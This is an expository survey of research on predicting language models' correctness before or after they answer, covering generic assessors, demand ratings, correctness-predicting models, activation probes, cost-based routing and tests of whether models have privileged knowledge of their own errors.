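### Adapting to a new model from 100 questions

An assessor fitted to one model's results can become outdated when the provider releases a new version. Companies such as OpenAI retire old versions, so developers have to switch, and running the whole test on each new version is expensive. *100 instances is all you need* proposes a *generic assessor*, which learns from the results of many earlier models and needs only a short test of the new one.

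A generic assessor needs some description of each model as well as each question. The number of parameters or the contents of the training data might serve, but companies often keep these secret. The researchers instead describe a model by its results on a small set of *reference questions*. With 100 reference questions, the description is a list of 100 ones and zeros. The assessor then estimates

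h(g(m), f(p)),

where g(m) is that list for model m and f(p) is the embedding of the new question. Training uses every combination of an earlier model and a training question. When a new model comes out, the developer gives it the 100 reference questions, grades the answers and puts the resulting list into the assessor, which needs no retraining.

Suppose the new model fails most of the reference questions about spatial relations. If earlier models with similar results also failed other spatial questions, the assessor will predict that the new model has a low chance of answering those correctly too. This works only to the extent that the new model's strengths and weaknesses resemble combinations in the assessor's training data.

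The researchers tested the method on published results for 30 models from several companies. They also ran OpenAI's instruction-following models, up to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, on a collection of 22 reasoning datasets. On familiar kinds of question, the generic assessor did about as well as assessors fitted to each model's full results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate selection methods they tried, which makes the procedure easy to copy.

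On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the assessors did much worse and no method was clearly best. The researchers took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict. Another possible explanation is that embeddings capture the wrong features of a question. Two questions about tax law can have similar embeddings even if one asks for a date and the other needs five steps of calculation.

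### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tests this possibility with an assessor that uses ratings of each question's demands. Its first author, Lexin Zhou, also led the data-wrangling study, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. The ratings cover 18 demands. Eleven concern mental skills such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o rated each question on each demand from 0 to 5 or above, using written descriptions and examples of each level.

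The ratings distinguish questions by the abilities needed to answer them. In a well-known psychological test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the person tested must say where Sally will look for it. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Es, given several statements about As, Bs, Cs and Ds, might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for understanding other minds.

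The researchers collected results from 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a random forest on the 18 ratings and a nineteenth score for how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this method with a random forest that used averaged word embeddings and with a LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate target models.

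| Test questions | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned LLaMA ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. It did worse than the ratings when the questions changed, probably because it had learned details of wording and format that predicted success only in the benchmarks it was trained on. The word embeddings were worse than guessing on new benchmarks, but they came from GloVe, an older tool that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so this result is weak evidence about modern embeddings. The comparison with LLaMA is better evidence that demand ratings remain useful for predicting success on new questions.

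The demand-based assessor took four seconds to train for each target model, while fine-tuning LLaMA took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But a language model must first rate every new question on all the demands. If the target model is small, producing those ratings could take more compute than running it, which would remove one of the main attractions of the 2022 assessor.

Readable ratings also help explain an assessor's predictions. In a simplified example from the study, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The assessor should predict failure because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. Readable ratings therefore make an assessor easier to audit, but they may not be enough on their own. *Beyond the high score* (2025) cautions that the most effective training methods, such as XGBoost, which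 combines many decision trees, do not by themselves show how each input affects the prediction. An auditor can always measure how often an assessor is right, but needs readable inputs and further analysis to find out why.

Such analysis found that part of an assessor's success comes from how people write benchmarks, which is a weakness in the tests. According to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, an assessor still predicted fairly well with only three inputs: how unusual the question was, how much work it involved, and how hard it was to guess. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, for instance, but people seldom ask a language model multiple-choice questions at work.

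The models that reason before answering were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The predictor's AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, while its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers blame gaps in the training data, including a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, which left relatively few mistakes for the predictor to learn from.

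### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers, so they trained a single predictor on the past results of several models. This predictor, which they call a *Generalized Correctness Model*, reads the answer as well as the question.

Eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the MMLU exam questions in an average of 198 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers. Each training example contained the model's name, the question and the full response, followed by "yes" if the response was correct and "no" otherwise. The predictor's confidence that a new response is correct is the probability it assigns to "yes", much as in P(True).

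For comparison, the researchers trained eight separate predictors from Qwen3-8B, one for each target model. The general predictor beat all of them, on average by 0.041 in AUROC and 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. Each separate predictor was trained on an eighth as many graded answers, so some of the general predictor's advantage may come from its larger training set.

The next table compares the general predictor with each target model's own P(True) on MMLU. The predictor's training data included answers from Llama3-70B, but not from the other two models.

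| Target model | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, general predictor | Calibration error, own P(True) | Calibration error, general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

A predictor with 8 billion parameters judged Llama3-70B's answers far better than Llama3-70B did, although Llama3-70B is almost nine times larger. However, the comparison favours the predictor, because it had trained on thousands of Llama3-70B's graded answers, while P(True), the self-assessment method, used none. Llama3-70B was also easier to beat than Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that ranked its own answers almost as well as the general predictor did. Most of Qwen3-32B's disadvantage was in calibration.

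The results for the two unseen models are more useful to someone who has to keep up with new releases. On Phi-3-mini, the general predictor had a higher AUROC than a predictor trained only on that model's answers (0.876 against 0.853). On Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were equal. The approach also worked for a practical programming task, turning written requests into database queries. After training on records from that task, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B's queries, against 0.838 for a predictor trained on that model alone.

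### What the predictor learned from the records

Some of the general predictor's skill comes from recognising questions that most models find easy or hard. When Xiao and colleagues hid the models' answers, training on eight models instead of one improved accuracy by 2 percentage points. Revealing the letter of the chosen option added 7 points for the general predictor and 4 for the single-model one. The researchers conclude that the general predictor had become better at using its own knowledge of the subject to check answers.

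Knowing which model had answered mattered much less. A version trained on the question and the chosen letter, without the target model's name, had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.852 when the name was included and 0.810 for a single-model predictor. Accuracy fell more without the name, from 78.9% to 76.3%.

This suggests that much of what the predictor learned is a general skill of judging answers, which it practiced on the models' records, rather than the individual record of each model. That explains why it works on unseen models. It also suggests that when the predictor knows little about a question's subject, it can't check the answer and has to rely on each model's usual strengths and weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues note that the model's name may matter more on such questions.

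Past results can also help without any training. The researchers searched them for the five questions and answers most similar to the new one, then put these in the prompt with their grades. The examples raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC for judging Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796, but did not improve Qwen3-8B's. The general predictor reached 0.865 on the same answers and took about an eighth of a second per question, compared with 2.6 seconds for the prompting method.

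### New subjects and more answered questions

Moving to a new set of questions was harder than moving to a new model. On trivia, the general predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its estimates were poorly calibrated. Recalibrating it as described earlier, with roughly 700 graded trivia answers, brought its calibration error to 0.031, close to the trivia-trained predictor's 0.023. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a predictor in a new subject by recalibrating it on a few hundred graded answers, if its ranking carries over. Trivia and MMLU both test factual knowledge, so this was a fairly mild change.

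Xiao and colleagues also measured what share of questions a system could answer if no more than 5% of its answers could be wrong. Using the general predictor to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to keep raised that share by 30 percentage points compared with using Llama3-70B's own confidence, and by 10.8 points compared with using a predictor trained only on Llama3-70B's results. The 10.8 points are a better guide to what the general predictor adds for a developer who already has graded results, because Llama3-70B's own confidence was barely better than chance at ranking its answers.

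### The costs of relying on a record

Every outside predictor depends on graded answers. Benchmarks already have reference answers, so grading responses to them costs little. A hospital or law firm that wants predictions for its own questions may have to pay experts to write reference answers or grade the responses. Grading mistakes also limit the predictor, because it learns from some of them during training and others cause its correct predictions to be marked wrong in testing.

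Past results also become outdated when a model is updated. An assessor fitted to the old version may keep predicting failures that have been fixed and miss new ones. Testing the new version on 100 reference questions or using a general predictor reduces this problem, but both methods assume that new models fail in roughly the same ways as earlier ones. The sharper decline for o1 and other reasoning models on new benchmarks is a reason to check that assumption with each new generation. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on existing tests, so developers need harder questions to keep collecting useful examples of failure.

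If a model saw a public benchmark's questions during training, it may have memorised the answers, and its record will then overstate its ability on new questions. The demand ratings include a score for how unusual each question is, which is meant to allow for this, but that score is only an indirect sign of what the model has seen.

Even a complete and recent record can't make a question-only assessor perfect. A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail another that means the same thing. Both wordings would typically get the same demand ratings and so the same predicted chance of success.

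## The case for reading the model's activations before it answers

A *pre-generation probe* might distinguish two such wordings of a question because it uses the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing each wording. The model's answer depends on these numbers, so they may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the question's text or the model's stated confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites evidence that probes can find the right answer in a model's activations even when the model writes a wrong one.

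Reading the activations also takes almost no extra computation. The model has to process the question before it can answer, so it computes the activations anyway, and a simple probe needs only about one multiplication for each number it reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation went into running the target models on the training questions.

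### From a question to a score

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, or *vector*, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The updated vectors are the model's activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. Probes usually read the vector at the last token of the prompt, because it can include information from the whole question and the model computes the first word of its answer from it.

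To build a probe, a developer saves this vector for many questions, grades the target model's answers, and fits a classifier that predicts the grade from the vector. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on early layers predicted poorly and that the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

The simplest classifier uses the *difference of means*. Let w be the average vector for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, and let m be the midpoint between the two averages. The score of a new question with vector h is

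(h − m)·w / |w|,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |w| is the length of w. The score measures how far the question lies from the midpoint in the direction of the correct answers.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A new question at (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3, close to the average correct answer's 2.5 and far from the average wrong answer's −2.5. Since the method only estimates two averages, it needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 graded questions, and 2,560 worked as well as their full set of about 48,500.

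*Logistic regression* also scores questions along a single direction, but it chooses the direction by fitting the labels. It estimates

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b)),

where v contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Unlike the difference of means, it can give less weight to numbers that are noisy or that repeat each other's information, and it produces a probability. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred questions, however, it can fit coincidences in the training data, so researchers add a penalty for large weights.

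A small neural network can also learn combinations, such as an activation value that suggests a correct answer only when another value is low. This flexibility requires more care with training data and makes the result harder to interpret, because the network may do calculations that the target model never does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose a single direction to test whether models represent correctness in a simple form. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

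### What the model's words leave out

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. The probe had learned from labels that counted these replies the same as other wrong answers. Yet it gave those questions lower scores than questions the models tried and got wrong, which suggests that it was measuring something like confidence. Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses. For example, Mistral 7B said the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892, but he was born in 1882.

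In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations with what the models wrote while solving mathematics problems. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, so it gave readers little warning of errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the activations after the first reasoning step predicted whether the solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the text of that step. The probe was tested on only 89 solutions, and its AUROC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.634 to 0.840. It also read the activations slightly later than a probe that runs before the model starts writing.

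### Mathematics and code

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained pre-generation probes on several open models. For most of the mathematics tests, they sampled five answers to each problem and graded the most common one, which removes some of the randomness from the label. They compared the probes with classifiers that used only the length of the question or the frequency of its words.

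On the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set, the linear probes had AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.855. The target models were two math versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, which was run at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Predictors that used only the question's word frequencies had AUROCs between 0.761 and 0.783. The activations therefore improved the ranking for every target model, but much of the predictive information was already in the question's wording.

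The programming problems came from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and a model succeeded if at least one of its five programs passed the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a predictor that used word frequencies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 178 programs passed. Di Cicco trained a logistic regression to predict whether each program would pass from the model's activations before it began writing, choosing the layer using only the training tasks. The average AUROC over 50 random splits of the tasks was 0.881.

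Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might have been using the activations to estimate length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 activation values, then subtracted the line's prediction from each value. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explained little of its success.

Length is only one property of a prompt, though, and Di Cicco did not test a classifier trained on the text of the tasks. Given how well word frequencies worked for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the same benchmark, such a classifier might have come close to 0.881. Qwen3-4B was also limited to 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks needed long programs.

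### Hard for people and hard for the model

A probe could do well by recognising problems that nearly everyone finds hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained some probes to predict these ratings and others to predict how often the target model would succeed. They measured the rank correlation between predictions and results, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

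Activations seem to predict how hard a problem is for people better than they predict whether the model itself will solve it. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87 for the students' ratings, but only between 0.40 and 0.64 for the models' success rates. Part of this gap may arise because GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts at each problem, so its success rate could take just six values and many problems tied. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts, and the correlation with their success rates was still only 0.64.

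Even so, the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did, at every level of effort. So the probes had learned something about what is difficult for this model in particular, which makes them more useful than human difficulty ratings for deciding which problems to give it. A classifier trained on the same results could have learned some of this from the text of the problems, though.

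### Choosing a model before it answers

An early estimate lets a system send easy questions to a cheap model and save the expensive one for questions that need it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each available model and chose the model with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the probe's estimate of success, c is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of cost. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the two models cost 0.1 and 1. If their chances of success are 85% and 95%, they score 0.83 and 0.75, so the system picks the cheap one. On a harder problem with chances of 30% and 80%, the scores are 0.28 and 0.60, and it picks the expensive one.

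The researchers applied this rule to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. On MATH, using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for every question cost $40.00 and gave 92.0% accuracy. Using the probes to choose among the candidates cost $12.56 and gave 92.1%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that routing can reduce cost by up to 70%. The 70% figure accounts for the cost of running each question through every candidate model to get its activations.

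Much of the saving was available without probes, because high effort was poor value on MATH. GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort solved 91.4% of the problems for $11.78. One probe setting solved 91.7% for $10.35, about 12% less, not counting the cost of reading activations. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the probes did no better than sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also slightly cheaper.

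Better estimates could save much more. With perfect predictions of which models would succeed, the same rule would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44. The reported trade-offs come from trying many values of λ, but a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results.

### Why long reasoning is harder to predict

GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate as it reasoned for longer, but the probes became worse at predicting its mistakes. Their average AUROC across three sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort. The researchers took this as a sign that the information was still in the activations but no longer lay along a single direction.

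The results are less consistent when each set is considered separately. The table shows the linear probe's AUROC. AIME is a harder competition than the AMC, and the averages above exclude the AMC problems.

| Problems | Number in test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
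| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B got only two of the 30 AIME problems wrong, so the probe's AUROC there depends entirely on where it ranked those two. The neural network's apparent recovery has the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.858 on AIME, but it did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610).

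The AMC results are better evidence that longer reasoning makes failures harder to predict, because they cover nearly 3,000 problems and the scores fall steadily. On MATH, the AUROC was also lower for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (0.739) than for the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.838), a model of the same family and size. But the probe's performance stayed steady for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, so the decline does not always occur.

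A likely explanation is that much of what decides the outcome happens after the probe reads the activations. When a model answers immediately, the activations at the last token lead directly to the answer. When it reasons first, it may write thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random and each affecting the ones that follow. If a solution takes 100 steps and each has a 0.5% chance of an uncorrected mistake, about 39% of attempts will fail. Even a perfect probe could not predict which ones, because the activations before the first step are the same for every attempt. Taking the most common of five answers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

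*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its experiments stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. The model rarely gave the right answer early on, and its accuracy improved as it continued reasoning. Longer reasoning may also remove the most predictable failures, such as those on problems the model could solve with more steps. The remaining mistakes would then depend more on chance.

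In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Before the models wrote anything, the networks predicted whether they would solve problems from three mathematics datasets. The predictions were 60% to 76.4% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They were also 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points more accurate than those of BERT, a text classifier that read the prompt.

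Waiting for the complete solution raised prediction accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B from 60% to 69.4% on algebra questions, but not on olympiad problems, where it was 76.4% before the solution and 75.9% after. These solutions were limited to 512 tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B could use up to 131,072, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason at great length.

### Surface patterns in the question

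If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict many of its errors just by detecting which questions are about history. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that such shortcuts explain much of the success that earlier studies reported. A probe can also use the form of the question, since a model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. It can even learn which kinds of question are graded against incomplete answer lists. One dataset, for example, accepted only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he worked in several.

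To measure the effect, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, using question embeddings from a tiny model, sBERT, instead of LLaMA-3-8B's activations. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, even though its only information about LLaMA-3-8B was the labels marking its answers right or wrong.

The researchers also rearranged two datasets, ParaRel and Explain, so that the training and test questions covered different subject areas. ParaRel questions have short factual answers, while Explain questions need longer ones. The table compares the AUROCs.

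| Test questions | sBERT, question only | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On familiar ParaRel questions, sBERT matched most of the probe's success using only the question text, without LLaMA-3-8B's activations. Both methods did much worse on new subjects, but the probe kept an advantage. This suggests that the activations add some information, though less than an AUROC of 0.888 implies. The gap between the two methods may still overstate what the activations add, because sBERT is small and a stronger text model might have predicted more of the errors. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for instance, an assessor with stronger embeddings outperformed the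 probe on familiar trivia for most models.

Seo and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal. They asked LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On new ParaRel subjects, this score had an AUROC of 0.731, slightly above the probe's 0.703, and combining the two gave 0.761. A developer with full access to a model may therefore do better by using both its token probabilities and its activations.

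### Recall without correctness

Activations might also show whether a model is recalling something about a subject without showing whether what it recalls answers the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama. A model may associate him strongly with Chicago and correctly say that he studied there, but the same association may lead it to say, wrongly, that he was born there. Both answers come from similar internal processing, so a probe has little to distinguish them by.

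The researchers tested this on 12,293 factual prompts by dividing the models' errors into two groups. They blocked the model's access to information about the person or thing in the prompt and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was large, they attributed the error to an association with that subject. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 wrong answers that came from associations, and 7,381 wrong answers that did not.

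A probe on LLaMA-3-8B's last-token activations had an AUROC of 0.93 when distinguishing right answers from errors that didn't come from associations, but only 0.69 for errors that did. The AUROC for the answer token's probability fell further, from 0.86 to 0.49. The grouping may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers sorted the errors by how the model had processed the subject, which a probe can also detect.

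These results weaken the claim that a probe finds a general signal of correctness. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations contained some information besides recall, but not enough for a user to rely on. Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on well-known subjects. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a probe will miss more errors in ordinary use than its average score suggests.

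### Controls that could answer the objections

A fair test would compare the probe with a strong text classifier trained on the same labels, using subjects and question formats that neither was trained on. It would report results on associated errors separately, since good results on easy cases could otherwise obscure poor performance on these errors. For programming tasks, it would control for prompt length, expected program length and problem difficulty.

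Comparing several attempts at the same problem holds its difficulty constant. This test cannot be used on a pre-generation probe, because every attempt starts from the same activations, but it can be used on a probe that reads the model during its reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues made this comparison, wrong attempts had higher error scores on average in four ordinary models, though the difference was very small for Qwen2.5-14B. Each model had at most 24 problems with both right and wrong attempts.

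The signal was also too weak to pick the best attempt. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts at each problem, choosing the one the probe rated safest gave an accuracy of 62%, while taking the most common answer gave 75%. Yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 across problems when applied to completed solutions, probably in large part because it was detecting hard problems rather than faulty reasoning.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read the prompt and those tokens. The probe did not beat every method that used the visible text, but its signal helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

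One way to test a pre-generation probe is to keep the question fixed and change the model whose activations it reads. If an unrelated model's activations predict the target model's errors equally well, the probe is using information about the question that an outside predictor could also obtain.

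## Does a model know something about its own correctness that outsiders cannot see?

Changing the model behind the probe is one version of a more general test for privileged knowledge. A model has such knowledge only if its own estimate, or a probe on its activations, predicts the model's correctness better than an equally capable outsider given the same questions, graded results and training. Predicting its own errors well is not enough, since an outsider can also identify questions that are hard for every model.

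No two models have quite the same abilities, so researchers swap the roles. Let S(A, B) be the AUROC when model A predicts whether model B is right. If A is simply the better predictor, it should lead B by a similar margin whichever model they are predicting. Privileged knowledge would help each model only with itself, so it would make

[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, B) − S(B, B)]

greater than zero. The first bracket is A's lead when the target is A, and the second is A's lead when the target is B.

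### Two models predict each other

Xiao and colleagues ran this swap with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The two models have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so the same fine-tuning should affect them in similar ways. The researchers graded both models' answers to MMLU exam questions, then trained each model to predict its own grades and the other's, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the response being graded added. The table gives the AUROCs.

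| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the responses were visible, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Qwen is stronger on the material and can check responses better. It answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

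The question-only version is fairer because the predictor has no response to check. It has to estimate how the target model will do, and knowing the subject helps less. In this version, Llama predicted its own correctness about as well as Qwen predicted Llama's, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

They emphasise accuracy, which is a weak basis for that conclusion. Llama predicted its own successes and failures with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%, but always guessing that Llama would be right would also have scored about 78%. The AUROCs are more informative and leave some room for doubt. From the questions alone, Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when the target was Qwen, but only 0.006 higher when the target was Llama. The difference of 0.025 is in the direction expected if models have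 privileged knowledge of their own correctness. The same calculation gives 0.018 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.010 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

These differences may be noise. Xiao and colleagues report no margins of error for them, and two of their results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own correctness from questions alone, 0.719 and 0.730, differ by as much as the smallest of the three differences. The swap therefore rules out a large self-prediction advantage on MMLU but not a small one.

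When the predictors could see the responses, the result was negative, at −0.033 for the large pair and −0.028 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Each model was relatively worse at judging its own answers, probably because it made the same mistakes when checking them.

The researchers also compared five small models without fine-tuning them, because fine-tuning might have overwritten any information the models had about their own correctness. A model's general ability mattered far more than whether it was predicting its own correctness. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five targets, and it did worst when the target was itself (an AUROC of 0.794, against 0.819 to 0.844 for the others). Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 for its own correctness, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.822 for the same target.

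### Questions on which the models disagree

It is hard to test whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can when the two succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. If one could perfectly predict its own results, it could use those predictions for the other model and be right 80% of the time, without any information about that model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such agreement can hide a model's privileged knowledge of its own correctness, so equal accuracy on ordinary test questions does not show that the model has none.

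They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each target model, they trained several pre-generation probes on the same labels. The *self-probe* read the target model's activations on the question, and the *outside probes* each read another model's activations on the same question. One of the outside models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, only converts text into embeddings and cannot answer questions.

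On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly better on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness. Gemma's activations may just represent questions better, which would help a probe for any model.

The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. The researchers then scored the same probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This left 1,588 to 2,320 of the study's 10,000 TriviaQA trivia questions for each pair of models. On this subset, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of target model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

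The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreement subset only for scoring. In that subset, the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong. If they had also trained the outside probe on this subset, it could have learned to detect the outsider's own success and reverse the prediction. It would then have predicted the target's success as accurately as it detected the outsider's, without any information about the target.

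Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not a gain of five points in AUROC but the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score,

(self − outside) / (1 − outside).

If the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the advantage is 5%. When the test also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the self-probes' gains for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The gains were statistically significant for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka, the third factual dataset.

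The reported gains and percentages imply that the self-probes' average AUROC on the disagreement subset was only between about 0.5 and 0.6. The outside probes were close to chance. Even a probe with full access to the target model would therefore predict correctness poorly on the questions where privileged knowledge should matter most.

Selecting these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama's activations show that it recalls the answer. A probe trained on those activations to predict Qwen's correctness will rate Qwen as more likely to be right, because the two models usually succeed together. But on the disagreement subset, Qwen is wrong whenever Llama is right. Ashuach and colleagues note that the outside probes lost much more accuracy than the self-probes on this subset, and argue that harder questions alone would have hurt both equally. The built-in disadvantage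 could explain part of that loss. It does not undermine the finding that activations contain something specific to each model, since Llama's own chances of success could hardly mislead a probe unless Llama's activations revealed them. But the gap on these questions overstates how much this information improves predictions on an ordinary mixture of questions, where self-probes and outside probes performed about equally well.

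On factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage over outside probes in the early layers, which mostly represent the wording and grammar of the question. The advantage became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model and grew in later layers. This pattern would fit an advantage that comes from the model retrieving a fact, or failing to, as it processes the question. On MATH, the gap between the self-probe and outside probes stayed around zero at every depth. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, outside probes did better at most depths, though the disagreement subsets had only 142 to 216 problems.

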